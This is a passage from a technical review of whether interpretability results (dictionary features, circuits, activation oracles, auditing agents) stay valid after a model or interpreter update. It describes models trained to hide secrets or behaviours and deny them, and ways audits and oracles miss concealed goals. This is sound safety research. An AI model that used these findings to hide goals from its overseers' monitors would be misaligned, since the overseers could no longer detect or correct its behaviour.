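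Old dictionaries also work fairly well after pruning, which compresses a model by setting its less important weights to zero. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights in the main parts of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. They compared each model's original dictionary with a new one trained on the pruned model, and judged the original only slightly worse overall. The original did better on one measure for Gemma, scoring 0.852 against 0.824, where 1 is best. This measure is how well the model's predictions hold up when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real attention outputs. These scores describe whole dictionaries, so they can't show whether any particular feature survived.

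Reuse becomes harder as the checkpoints grow further apart. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a dictionary fitted to the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M failed on checkpoints from early in training. That dictionary described the matrix that turns activations into word predictions, while ordinary dictionaries describe the activations themselves, so the result only suggests that ordinary dictionaries would fail too.

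A new release may have activations of a different width, and then the old dictionary cannot run at all without a translation. Model stitching supplies one by realignment in the opposite direction, with a map from the old model's activations to the new model's:

h_B ≈ T·h_A + t

Each old feature direction d then becomes T·d in the new model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues used this mapping in 2025 to move dictionaries between language models of different sizes. Starting from a translated dictionary cut the compute needed to train one for the larger model by up to half, though some kinds of feature transferred better than others. The fit minimises average error, so a feature that is rarely active has little influence on T. A developer should therefore test the translated version of feature 4,112 on text that ought to activate it.

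### Blurred features in quantized models

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, kept public dictionaries for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B fixed while rounding the models' weights to between 8 and 4 bits. Duan ran the same text through the original and rounded models, recorded how strongly each feature fired on every token, and computed the correlation between each feature's activity in the two models. Features with a correlation above 0.9 "survived", those below 0.5 were "damaged", and those in between were "degraded". At a correlation of 0.7, a feature's old activity accounts for only about half the variation in its new activity.

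The table compares survival with the change in perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a negative change is an improvement.

| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: perplexity | Pythia-70M: features that survived | Gemma-2-2B: perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
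| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 8 bits almost every feature survived. At 7 bits Gemma's predictions improved, but nearly a fifth of its features degraded. At 6 bits almost half degraded, although none fell below 0.5, so rounding had damaged these features without destroying them.

The feature measurements are stronger evidence than the perplexity figures. Gemma's perplexity before any rounding was 459 when Duan scored the text in short blocks and 46 with longer, overlapping windows. At 6 bits, perplexity changed by +4.0% with one method and −3.5% with the other, so a small improvement may be due more to the test than to the model. The feature survival rate also depends on its cut-off. For Pythia at 6 bits, it is 80.1% with a cut-off of 0.8 and 44.4% with 0.95. Still, a developer who checked only perplexity at 6 or 7 bits would have seen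 a change of a few percent in Gemma and missed a much larger one in its features.

In the probe benchmark described earlier, quantization did almost no harm. The results may differ partly because Duan's feature study rounded with a single scale for each output channel, which is cruder than the methods most developers use. The tests also differ, because a probe has to rank whole prompts correctly, and a little noise on each token may not change the ranking, whereas a feature has to match its old activity token by token.

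Duan used four statistics measured on the original model to predict which features would survive 6-bit rounding, with an AUC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. Peak activation was the best single predictor. In Gemma, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Pruning that worsened perplexity by a similar amount affected mostly the same features. A developer could therefore list the features with low peak activations before rounding or pruning a model, and check those first afterwards.

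These figures may overstate how well safety monitors hold up after an update. Duan counted only features that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens, which left 7,144 of the 16,384 in the Gemma dictionary. A feature for something as rare as concealment would probably be excluded. Correlation also ignores scale. A feature that fires at half its old strength on every token has a correlation of 1 and counts as surviving, but it may never reach the alarm level that the developer set on the original model.

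### What a feature does

Researchers test a feature's effect by setting its coefficient to a chosen value while the model runs and seeing how the answers change. Duan did not run such tests and names them as the next step. Duan also warns that Borobia and colleagues, in earlier work on pruned models, found that how well a feature survived did not necessarily predict how much removing it would matter.

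Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to stop chat models from correctly answering questions on hazardous biology. They used only questions the model got right under all 24 orderings of the four answers. For the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, they took about ten biology features from a Gemma Scope dictionary and set them to a large negative value whenever they fired. The model then got many of the questions wrong. Pushing along the directions of randomly chosen features at the same moments had a much weaker effect, so the content of the biology features mattered in the chat model.

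On an older chat model, gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked as well as the biology ones, even though Farrell and colleagues had trained the dictionary themselves for the study. A label can therefore overstate what a feature does even before the model is updated. The researchers did not repeat the experiment on the base models, so their results can't show whether chat training changed the size of the effect.

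The developer would change feature 4,112 in the same way in A and B, on the same prompts, and compare the answers. They would also change a random feature by the same amount, to measure how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. The honesty direction that still worked in Llama-3.3-70B after harmful fine-tuning passed a test much like this. Few other results on features come as close to the claim a safety case would make.

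### Two dictionaries for the same model

Some studies train a new dictionary on each checkpoint and then look for matching features. The differences they find reflect both the update and the training of a second dictionary, and the training alone can have a large effect. Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that dictionaries trained on the same model and data, with only the random seed changed, learn different features. In a large dictionary for Llama-3-8B, only about 30% of features appeared under both seeds.

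The features in a dictionary also depend on its settings. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared pairs of dictionaries of the same size that differed in how many features could be active at once. With 512 features, 76.0% had a close match in the other dictionary (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The share fell to 72.0% with 4,096 features and 50.3% with 32,768. Two dictionaries can also perform equally well without sharing features, as the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states.

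These baselines change how one reads an early, much starker result. Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, trained a one-layer language model on English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and another on children's stories, then merged the two copies into a fourth model. They trained a new dictionary of 16,384 features for each model and counted a feature as persisting if its correlation with some feature in the next model exceeded 0.8. Only 959 features of the original model persisted into either fine-tuned copy, and 481 of those persisted into the merged model.

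Horn and Elliott conclude that fine-tuning and merging dilute features. That is probably true to some extent, but the study has no second dictionary for the original model, so the reader cannot tell how many of the lost features would have gone missing even if the model had not changed. Each dictionary was also trained on a different mixture of text. The individual cases are more convincing than the number of lost features. A feature for assigning a value to a variable appeared in all four models, with an average correlation of 85.1%. A feature for Python's error handling had a best match of only 40.8% in the Lua model, where it was no longer of much use.

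The problem compounds when researchers follow features through many checkpoints. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a new dictionary at every checkpoint and matches features between neighbouring checkpoints to maximise their total correlation. Suppose each new dictionary misses a random 10% of the features still in the model. After ten checkpoints, only 35% of the original features would have an unbroken line of matches, even if the model had kept all of them. In practice the losses would not be random, since strong features reappear more reliably, but the matching would still undercount the features that survived.

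A developer can separate the effect of an update from the variation between dictionary training runs by training a second dictionary on the old model, A. If 60% of the features in A's first dictionary have a match in the second, and 55% have a match in a dictionary trained on the updated model, B, the update explains little of the mismatch between A's and B's dictionaries. Freezing the old dictionary, as Duan did, avoids this variation but cannot reveal features that are new in B.

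### Circuits keep their parts and change their connections

Researchers usually represent a language model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. An edge connects two nodes when one takes the other's output as input. To find a circuit, a program estimates how much the model's output would change if each edge carried the value it has on an altered prompt, such as "12 − 7" in place of "12 + 7". It then keeps the edges with the largest effects.

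Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, used this method on Pythia-1.4B while they fine-tuned it on arithmetic it was bad at. Accuracy on sums with numbers up to 300, for example, rose from 18.3% to as much as 80.5% with LoRA. They extracted a new circuit at each of ten checkpoints, keeping 5% of the edges each time. Between checkpoints, the proportion of edges that changed was two to three times the proportion of nodes that changed. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The changes became smaller as accuracy levelled off. Edges also changed more than nodes in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, and when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights.

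Some of this gap follows from how researchers define a circuit. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so it could lose 19 of its 20 edges and still count as unchanged. A finding that covers only a circuit's components will therefore look more durable than one that also covers the edges between them.

In 2024, studies by Prakash and colleagues and by Chhabra and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly adds components to the circuits a model already has. Wang and colleagues point out that those studies used tasks the models could already do. GPT-2 scored about 98% on one of those tasks before fine-tuning. The earlier findings are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues if fine-tuning strengthens an existing skill along its old paths but builds new paths for a skill the model lacks.

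Developers usually need to know whether the circuit for one behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, survives training on another, such as programming. None of these experiments measured that. Wang and colleagues, for example, mapped the circuit for the same arithmetic that they taught the model.

A broader finding, about the method a model uses, may also last longer than one that names the components involved. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, complain that most circuit research studies a single model and often a single checkpoint. They cite one exception, by Tigges and colleagues (2024), which followed circuits through training and across model sizes. In that work, the overall method a model used stayed consistent, though the components that carried it out could change.

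### An extreme update

The largest recorded shifts come from post-training that turns an ordinary language model into a masked diffusion model. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, using the text on both sides, whereas an ordinary model writes from left to right. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two masked diffusion models, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, with the ordinary models they were built from, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B respectively.

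For each task they used 500 examples that both models of a pair got right, and they kept the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in each model. They report the overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two sets. The table converts this ratio into the approximate number of shared edges out of 1,000. The last column gives the average layer of the highest-scoring components in the Qwen pair.

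| Task | Shared edges, Qwen to Dream | Shared edges, Llama to DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, Qwen → Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right one of two names | 324 | 162 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| Give a year later than the one in the prompt | 450 | 102 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Combine given numbers to reach a target | 16 | 62 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
| Fill a gap between two passages | 367 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 |

In the first two tasks, the model can find the answer from the preceding text. In the last two, it must consider the whole sequence. Kong and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the inherited computation where it suits the task and reorganises it where it does not. The depth figures support this, since in both pairs of models the computation moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier on the last two tasks and much less on the first two. The edge counts support it less well. The Llama pair shared fewer edges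 on the names task than the Qwen pair did on the gap-filling task, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the kind of task.

A small overlap can still contain the important part of a circuit. In the names task, disabling the edges both models shared cut accuracy to 28.1%. Disabling the same number of random edges outside the shared set left it at 92.4%.

Finding that only a third of a circuit's edges carried over after an update suggests that the old finding is stale only if two maps of the same unchanged model would share many more.

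### Different circuits from an unchanged model

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five unchanged Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion weights. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in the sequence, such as predicting D after A B C when A B C D had already appeared. Within each model, the study varied only how common the tokens were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, and ran the extraction three times in each condition.

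A circuit from one band also worked on the others, although the circuits looked specialised. Those from rare tokens were larger, and edges differed between bands, but they also differed between repeated extractions within the same band. In every model above 70 million weights, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues explain that a model often has several routes to the same answer. An extraction method that removes edges one by one has to drop some of these routes, and small differences in the examples can determine which ones it drops.

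To check that its tests could detect a real difference, the study trained small models to use two separate rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. The tests found both the different structure and the different computation. The copying result is limited because the transfer test could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points or more, depending on the model, and the study did not look for specialisation within a component.

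Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits raised their apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. The test keeps every outgoing connection of each node that starts one of the circuit's edges, which can add many edges that were never part of the circuit. A developer who tested A's circuit on B this way might see it pass even if the claimed connections no longer mattered.

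The choice of examples causes similar instability, and Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a partial remedy. Their procedure makes many copies of the example set, deletes each example from each copy with probability p, and extracts a circuit from every copy. A component counts as certified if the copies agree about it, in or out, more than a share τ of the time. The procedure leaves the others out of the circuit. A certified verdict then provably stays the same, with 99.9% confidence, if someone adds, removes or swaps up to

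r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

examples. With τ at 0.95 and p at 0.6, r is 1. A p of 0.99 raises r to 59, but then only one example in 100 remains in each copy, so the method needs a large set. On three language tasks with GPT-2, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer edges.

The guarantee covers changes to the examples but assumes that the model stays the same, so certifying a circuit on A guarantees nothing about it on B. Certification can still help if the developer certifies circuits on both checkpoints with the same examples. If a component is then certified as part of the circuit on A but as outside it on B, an unlucky choice of a few examples cannot explain the difference.

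The developer can also test the old finding by running A's circuit inside B with everything outside the circuit disabled. If the circuit still produces the behaviour, the finding that it is sufficient holds for B, even if a newly extracted map looks very different. If it fails, the developer should check that a second circuit extracted from A passes the same test on A before attributing the failure to the update.

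### Studying the change itself

Model diffing methods search directly for what an update changed, and their results could support the irrelevance premise of the carry-over argument.

Anthropic researchers introduced one of these methods, the crosscoder, in 2024. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both checkpoints at once. It computes one set of coefficients fᵢ for each token and uses them to reconstruct both models' activations:

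h_A ≈ b_A + f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + …

h_B ≈ b_B + f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + …

Each feature i has two directions, dᵢᴬ in model A and dᵢᴮ in model B. If they have similar lengths, both models use the feature. If dᵢᴬ has a length near zero, the feature appears to be new in B. A researcher can then read the list of new features instead of auditing B from the beginning.

The list can be wrong because crosscoder training, to keep few features active, adds a penalty of λfᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) for each feature. Suppose a concept contributes an amount c to a model's activation, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with an amount s. Considered alone, the best s minimises (c − s)² + λs, which gives s = c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept that contributes 0.4 in A and 3 in B gets a reconstruction of 0 in A and 2.5 in B, so it looks new in B even though A already had it.

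The penalty also allows the crosscoder to split a concept in two. The penalty for one shared feature is λf(‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖). The penalty for two separate features, one for A and one for B, that fire together on the same text is λf‖dᴬ‖ + λf‖dᴮ‖, which is the same. The crosscoder may therefore learn two features where one would do, making it look as if the update deleted a concept and created another when nothing changed.

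Minder, Dumas and colleagues found both errors in 2025 when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. They measured how well the direction of each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activations, and found that many of these features were already present in the base model. Training with a limit on the number of active features, instead of a penalty on their size, largely solved the problem. Under this limit, a split concept counts as two active features instead of one. Several of the remaining chat-only features were connected with refusal. A crosscoder is still a newly trained dictionary, so a developer should check that a second crosscoder, trained with another seed, finds the same new features.

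A simpler method, which needs no dictionary, is to run the same text through both checkpoints and average the difference h_B − h_A. In another 2025 paper, Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this on the first few tokens of texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. The average difference revealed the subject of the training. When they added it to the model's activations to amplify it, the model wrote text that resembled the training data. An AI agent with access to these results was much better at identifying what the model had learned from fine-tuning than agents that could only question the model.

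They also give the main reason not to rely on this success. They suspect that the strong trace comes from overtraining the models during fine-tuning on narrow data, such as documents repeating one false fact. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace. Auditing methods are usually tested on models like these, so a tool that does well on them may do much worse on an ordinary update.

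The developer's update from A to B is an ordinary one in this sense, so any trace of a concealed goal would be mixed with everything else the corrections taught. If the average difference between A and B shows only a shift towards better code, that is another null result. The developer could measure the method's sensitivity by training copies of A on the same corrections plus a small share of examples that teach a hidden goal, then finding the smallest share at which the method still detects the goal.

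## Changes to the interpreter

In the invented example, the developer replaced the oracle O1 with O2 in the same month that it replaced A with B. If O2's output indicates a concealed goal in B, the update may have created that goal, or O2 may have detected something that O1 would have missed in either checkpoint. To tell which, the developer has to know how changing the interpreter affects the results on the same model.

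| Change | Effect on an old finding about A | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A newer model replaces the interpreter | It stands until the newer interpreter contradicts it | Run the new interpreter on A's stored activations |
| The developer retrains the interpreter on B | It stands, but the old error rates don't describe the retrained interpreter | Measure the error rates again, on B |
| The developer rewords the questions or adds tools | It stands for the old procedure only | Repeat the old audit of A with the new procedure |
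| Someone discovers that the interpreter was faulty | It may never have had any support | Find every result that came from the faulty version |

Replacing, retraining or re-prompting an interpreter makes old and new results hard to compare. A fault in the interpreter can undermine old results even if neither the interpreter nor the model has changed since.

### An oracle that has never seen the updated model

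Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on activations from layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the subject model. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion, so a developer could feasibly train a new oracle after every update.

A fine-tuned model may not need a new interpreter. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles trained only on the original models could still recover secrets from fine-tuned versions. On the secret-word game, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden instructions in their prompts, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. It also beat the earlier methods on models that knew the user's gender but denied it. On two of the three tests, it did at least as well as the best method that didn't use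 activations, which was to have the model complete a user message beginning "The secret is".

A fourth test used models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The researchers gave the oracle the difference between the updated and original activations, a kind of input that was not in its training data. An auditing agent that relied on the oracle's answers scored 2 out of 5, which meant it had identified the subject of the fine-tuning. The agent got the same score with a model-diffing method that needed separate tuning for each model.

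This is good evidence that an oracle can keep working after a light update. It is weak support for trusting an oracle that finds nothing, since the oracle missed the secret word almost four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues add that their oracles often guess wrongly and rarely express doubt, and that normal post-training changes a model in many more ways than their fine-tuning did.

Training an oracle on more kinds of question also gave the best score in ten of 12 combinations of model and test, which is a reason to expect O2 to be better than O1. But small changes in training can have large effects. One oracle trained only on questions about system prompts scored 91% on the gender test with one learning rate (the size of the training steps) and 65% with another. A developer that retrains an oracle with nearly the same recipe could end up with a much less sensitive one.

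### Oracles that learn to leave something out

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training the oracle on the updated model can make it worse at detecting what the update changed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists such training among the promising directions for this task.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to play the secret-word game with one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. "Cooperative" versions gave clues without saying the word, and "strict" versions refused to reveal anything. Half the versions trained only on the game, and the other half also trained on ordinary conversations. Bersia and Gaintseva then trained a separate oracle on each version's activations, using the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues. The effect was clearest for cooperative versions that had trained only on the game:

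| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A version hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| The version under examination | 35% | 51% |

Training an oracle on any of the fine-tuned versions made it worse, but training it on the version with the same secret made it far worse. The blind spot was specific to the secret word rather than to the model. Bersia and Gaintseva made a version that hid both "leaf" and "moon". On requests for a clue, the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 0.011, compared with 0.060 from the original model's oracle, but it still gave "moon" 0.239. The moon oracle was better at "leaf" and worse at "moon".

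A plausible reason is that the oracle learned to ignore a trace of the hidden word, because the trace was present in all the activations it was given but never helped it answer a training question.

The subject model still encoded the word, since the original oracle could read it from the same activations. The word may also have reached the retrained oracle, because a linear probe on that oracle's activations could identify which of the five words was hidden about 93% of the time on requests for a clue, where guessing would give 20%. However, examples from the same fine-tuned versions appeared in both the probe's training and test data, so it could have learned to recognise the version instead of the word. When Bersia and Gaintseva converted the leaf oracle's activations into word predictions, "leaf" typically ranked only about 8,800th, compared with third for the original oracle.

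In a more convincing test, Bersia and Gaintseva switched off part of each oracle's own fine-tuning, the LoRA correction in layers 18 to 23 of 36. The probability of the right word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3 for all five oracles, which would be hard to explain if the word had never reached them. The test used only 20 clue prompts per word.

The strict versions were harder for every oracle to read, and the gaps between oracles were smaller. Oracles trained on the version being examined still did not reliably beat those trained on other versions. A strict version is more like a model that conceals a goal, so the evidence is weakest in the setting that matters most to the developer. The experiment also covers only one model, five words and one kind of secret.

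The oracle's confidence did not indicate a problem. On one set of clue prompts, the leaf oracle gave its top guess a probability of 0.86, slightly higher than the original oracle's 0.80, but the probability of "leaf" fell from 0.63 to 0.28. On strict versions, the retrained oracles were much more confident in their answers than the original.

If the developer trains O2 on B, and B has a concealed goal that leaves a trace in all its activations, O2 might learn to ignore that goal while reading everything else well. This is a good reason to keep O1, which was trained on A, and run both.

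### One interpreter for many models

A developer could also build an interpreter so that part of it can be kept when the subject model changes. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes an interpreter that combines a decoder, which is a language model that answers questions, with adapters, which are small networks that translate another model's activations into inputs for the decoder. Each subject model and layer has its own adapter. The adapter first learns to help the decoder reconstruct the text behind an activation, and then both learn to answer questions about that text. For a new subject model, the developer can freeze the decoder and train only a new adapter.

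In one test, researchers adapted a decoder to Llama-3.1-8B, froze it and trained a new adapter for Qwen3-4B. The answers scored 0.260 for overlap with the reference answers, where 1 is a perfect match. Retraining both the decoder and the adapter for Qwen gave 0.254, so freezing the decoder did not measurably lower the score. An activation oracle scored 0.198.

This would keep the decoder constant between A and B, but the adapter, which extracts information from the model, would still change. When the researchers tested the parts separately, the adapter supplied the specific facts about the input, while tuning the decoder mainly improved how it carried out the task. The test questions covered the topic and facts of a short text the subject model had just processed, not anything it was hiding. It remains open whether a new adapter can develop the kind of blind spot that Bersia and Gaintseva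 found.

### New questions and new inputs

Changing only the wording of a question can also change the result. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They averaged the results over both orders of the two options, in case the oracle favoured the one it read last. If a developer used both orders to audit A but only one to audit B, a shift in the answers might come from the order of the options.

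The amount of input matters too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that an oracle invents fewer answers when it receives activations from more tokens, with the improvement roughly proportional to the number of tokens. But more tokens did not always help in the secret-word game, so a setting that improves one finding may weaken another.

Some changes have little effect. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tested a model trained to describe sparse-autoencoder features, whose prompt normally says which layer a feature comes from. When the researchers removed the layer number, 77.3% of the tokens in the model's descriptions stayed the same, and 75.2% did when they gave a wrong number. If the developer has kept A's activations, it can check such changes with little work, because it only needs to ask the old oracle the new question.

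### Feature labels from another language model

Using a new language model to label a sparse autoencoder's features may also change the labels. If the label on feature 4,112 changes from "withholding information from the user" to "polite refusals", the feature itself may be the same.

*FADE* (2025) compared several models on nearly all of its measures of label quality and found that stronger models generally write better labels. That is a reason to upgrade the interpreter, but upgrading makes old and new labels harder to compare. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) avoided this problem by using GPT-4o mini, the model that had written the public labels it compared with its own. It also relabelled 1,080 features and found that the new labels matched the public ones.

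In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much these choices matter by changing one part of the labelling process at a time, using dictionaries for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. One language model labelled each feature, and another scored the label. The "detection" score measures how well the scoring model can use the label to pick out passages that activate the feature. The "simulation" score measures how well it can predict the feature's activity on each token from the label.

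The table gives the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the scores that comes from consistent differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature gets the same score in every run, and a value near 0 means a feature's score in one run does not predict its score in another. Each cell lists the figure for Pythia first, then Apertus.

| What changed | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
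| Labelling model (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.44 |
| Wording of the label, with the same meaning | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Text collection | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| Random sample of passages | 0.18, 0.07 | −0.02, −0.05 |

Swapping the labelling model changed the scores much less than drawing a new sample of passages from the same collection did. After resampling, the ten best-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. But the average score across all features and the similarity of the labels usually stayed steady, so a developer who compared only old and new labels would not notice the instability.

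A developer who labels B's features after an update will normally collect new passages as well, so if feature 4,112 then gets a lower score, the cause could be the update, the new labelling model or the new sample. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the process with several samples, treating scores as unreliable if the correlation is below 0.5, and recording the name and version of the labelling model. They tested no more than 267 features per condition and used the same scoring model throughout, so they did not measure the effect of replacing it.

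Comparing labels from several models can show which labels depend on the choice of model. *DECODE* (2026) collects three explanations for each feature of a Gemma-2-9B dictionary and groups similar phrases, so a phrase that appears in only one explanation is a sign of disagreement. If three models agreed on the label for feature 4,112 in A, a different label from one new model is more likely to be due to that model.

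Another approach avoids labelling models. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the model's weights to calculate which words a feature makes more likely. To check this, they switched off features that promoted a coherent group of words and measured the effect on each feature's top word. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, the effect was larger than that of switching off a comparable feature with no coherent group. The method always gives the same answer for the same weights, so any difference between A and B comes from the model or the dictionary. However, only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma-2 models passed the test for coherence, and a feature for concealment might not promote any particular words.

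### Auditing agents with different tools

An auditing agent's results depend on its language model, its tools and its scaffold (the software that controls how it uses them), any of which can change between audits. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the tools and scaffold by auditing models with known hidden behaviours. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

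| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |

Without the helper, the text-continuation tool was no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent did not use it in two-thirds of the runs. The gain therefore depended on the scaffold as much as on the tool. Extra tools could also distract the agent. For example, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

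The tools' value also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had been trained less strongly against confessing it. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the same tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points. An upgrade that improves the agent on one test set could therefore weaken it on another.

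Sheshadri and colleagues used one language model as the investigator in all their main experiments, so their results do not show what happens when a developer replaces the investigator. They expect good scaffolding to matter less as agents become more capable. The success rates do not measure false reports, because every subject model had a planted behaviour and every run ended with ten guesses. If a developer's upgraded agent reports more problems in model B than the old agent did in model A, the developer needs to know how many it would report in model A.

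### Faults discovered later

Sometimes an interpreter turns out to have been wrong all along. For example, Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed that the crosscoder training penalty could make an old feature look new. This cast doubt on any earlier list of new features from that method, although neither the checkpoints nor the lists had changed.

Some of the old evidence may still be valid after a developer finds a fault. Suppose a bug in the developer's script sent activations from the wrong conversation to O1 on half of the 200 audit prompts. The answers on the other 100 prompts still count, but if nobody knows which prompts were affected, the developer has to set aside all 200 answers.

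*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a "swap test" that can catch some of these faults early. It checks whether the oracle's answer changes when it receives activations from a very different context. O1 answered "no" on 197 of the 200 prompts, so swapping the activations between most of them would not change its answer even if O1 worked perfectly. The test therefore needs some prompts where the right answer is "yes". The three role-play conversations that O1 flagged are slight evidence that it was reading the activations at all.

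The developer can find the affected results only if it recorded which version of the tool produced each one. It should also keep A's activations, or at least A's weights, so that it can repeat the audit with the repaired tool. The repair is itself a change to the interpreter, so error rates measured before it no longer apply. A tool fault can also affect the rest of a safety case, as the reactor example in the next section shows.

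### Reading both models with both interpreters

When the model and the interpreter have both changed, the developer can separate their effects by running each interpreter on each checkpoint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it makes 40 copies of A and plants a different concept in each, does the same with B, and counts how many concepts each oracle finds:

| | Planted in A | Planted in B |
|---|---|---|
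| O1 | 36 | 22 |
| O2 | 30 | 28 |

A developer that ran only the oracle it had at the time would compare 36 with 28. The difference looks like a modest loss of eight concepts, which the developer might attribute to the update or the new oracle.

The other two cells show that O1 lost 14 concepts when it moved from A to B, so its clean results on A are a poor guide to what it would notice in B. O2 found only two fewer in B than in A, so most of the concepts are still readable in B. O2 found six fewer concepts than O1 on A but six more on B, so which oracle is better depends on the model. How much the update hurt depends on the order of the changes. If the developer changes the oracle first, the oracle accounts for six of the eight lost concepts and the update for two. If it updates the model first, the update accounts for a loss of 14 and the oracle for a gain of six.

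The totals also don't show which concepts each oracle missed. O1 missed four in A, and O2 missed 12 in B, so the new audit would miss at least eight concepts that the old one would have caught. This is much worse if all eight concern deception than if they concern flattery. Running both oracles on B may help, but the totals don't show by how much. Together they could find anywhere from 28 of the concepts, if O1 finds nothing that O2 misses, to all 40.

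These differences change how much a report of "nothing found" lowers the chance of a concealed goal. The earlier example had a 10% initial chance of such a goal and a 1% rate of false reports. If real goals are as easy to find as the planted concepts, the chance falls to 1.1% after O1 finds nothing in A, to 3.3% after O2 finds nothing in B, and to 4.8% after O1 finds nothing in B. The developer who carried O1's result on A over to B would be claiming 1.1% for B.

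Forty concepts are also a small sample. If O2 finds 28 of them, its true success rate on concepts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. The gap between O2's 30 and 28 could easily be chance, but the gap between O1's 36 and 22 is too large to be explained by chance.

### What planted concepts can and cannot test

The comparison depends on knowing the right answers. Without them, a developer who sees O1 and O2 disagree about B can't tell which one is wrong. If O1 and O2 agree, both may have missed the same thing. Bersia and Gaintseva could detect the missing words only because they had chosen the words themselves.

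The answers must also be absent from the text that the subject model reads. Otherwise an oracle could reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that, without using the model's hidden knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning models on biographies of 100 invented people, then giving them only a person's name and asking the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food. On the open models, the oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model with no oracle training. The test set also needs models with no planted concepts, to measure false reports, and a check that each planted concept still affects behaviour. If the developer plants a concept in A and then applies the update, the update may erase the concept, and an oracle that reports nothing would be right.

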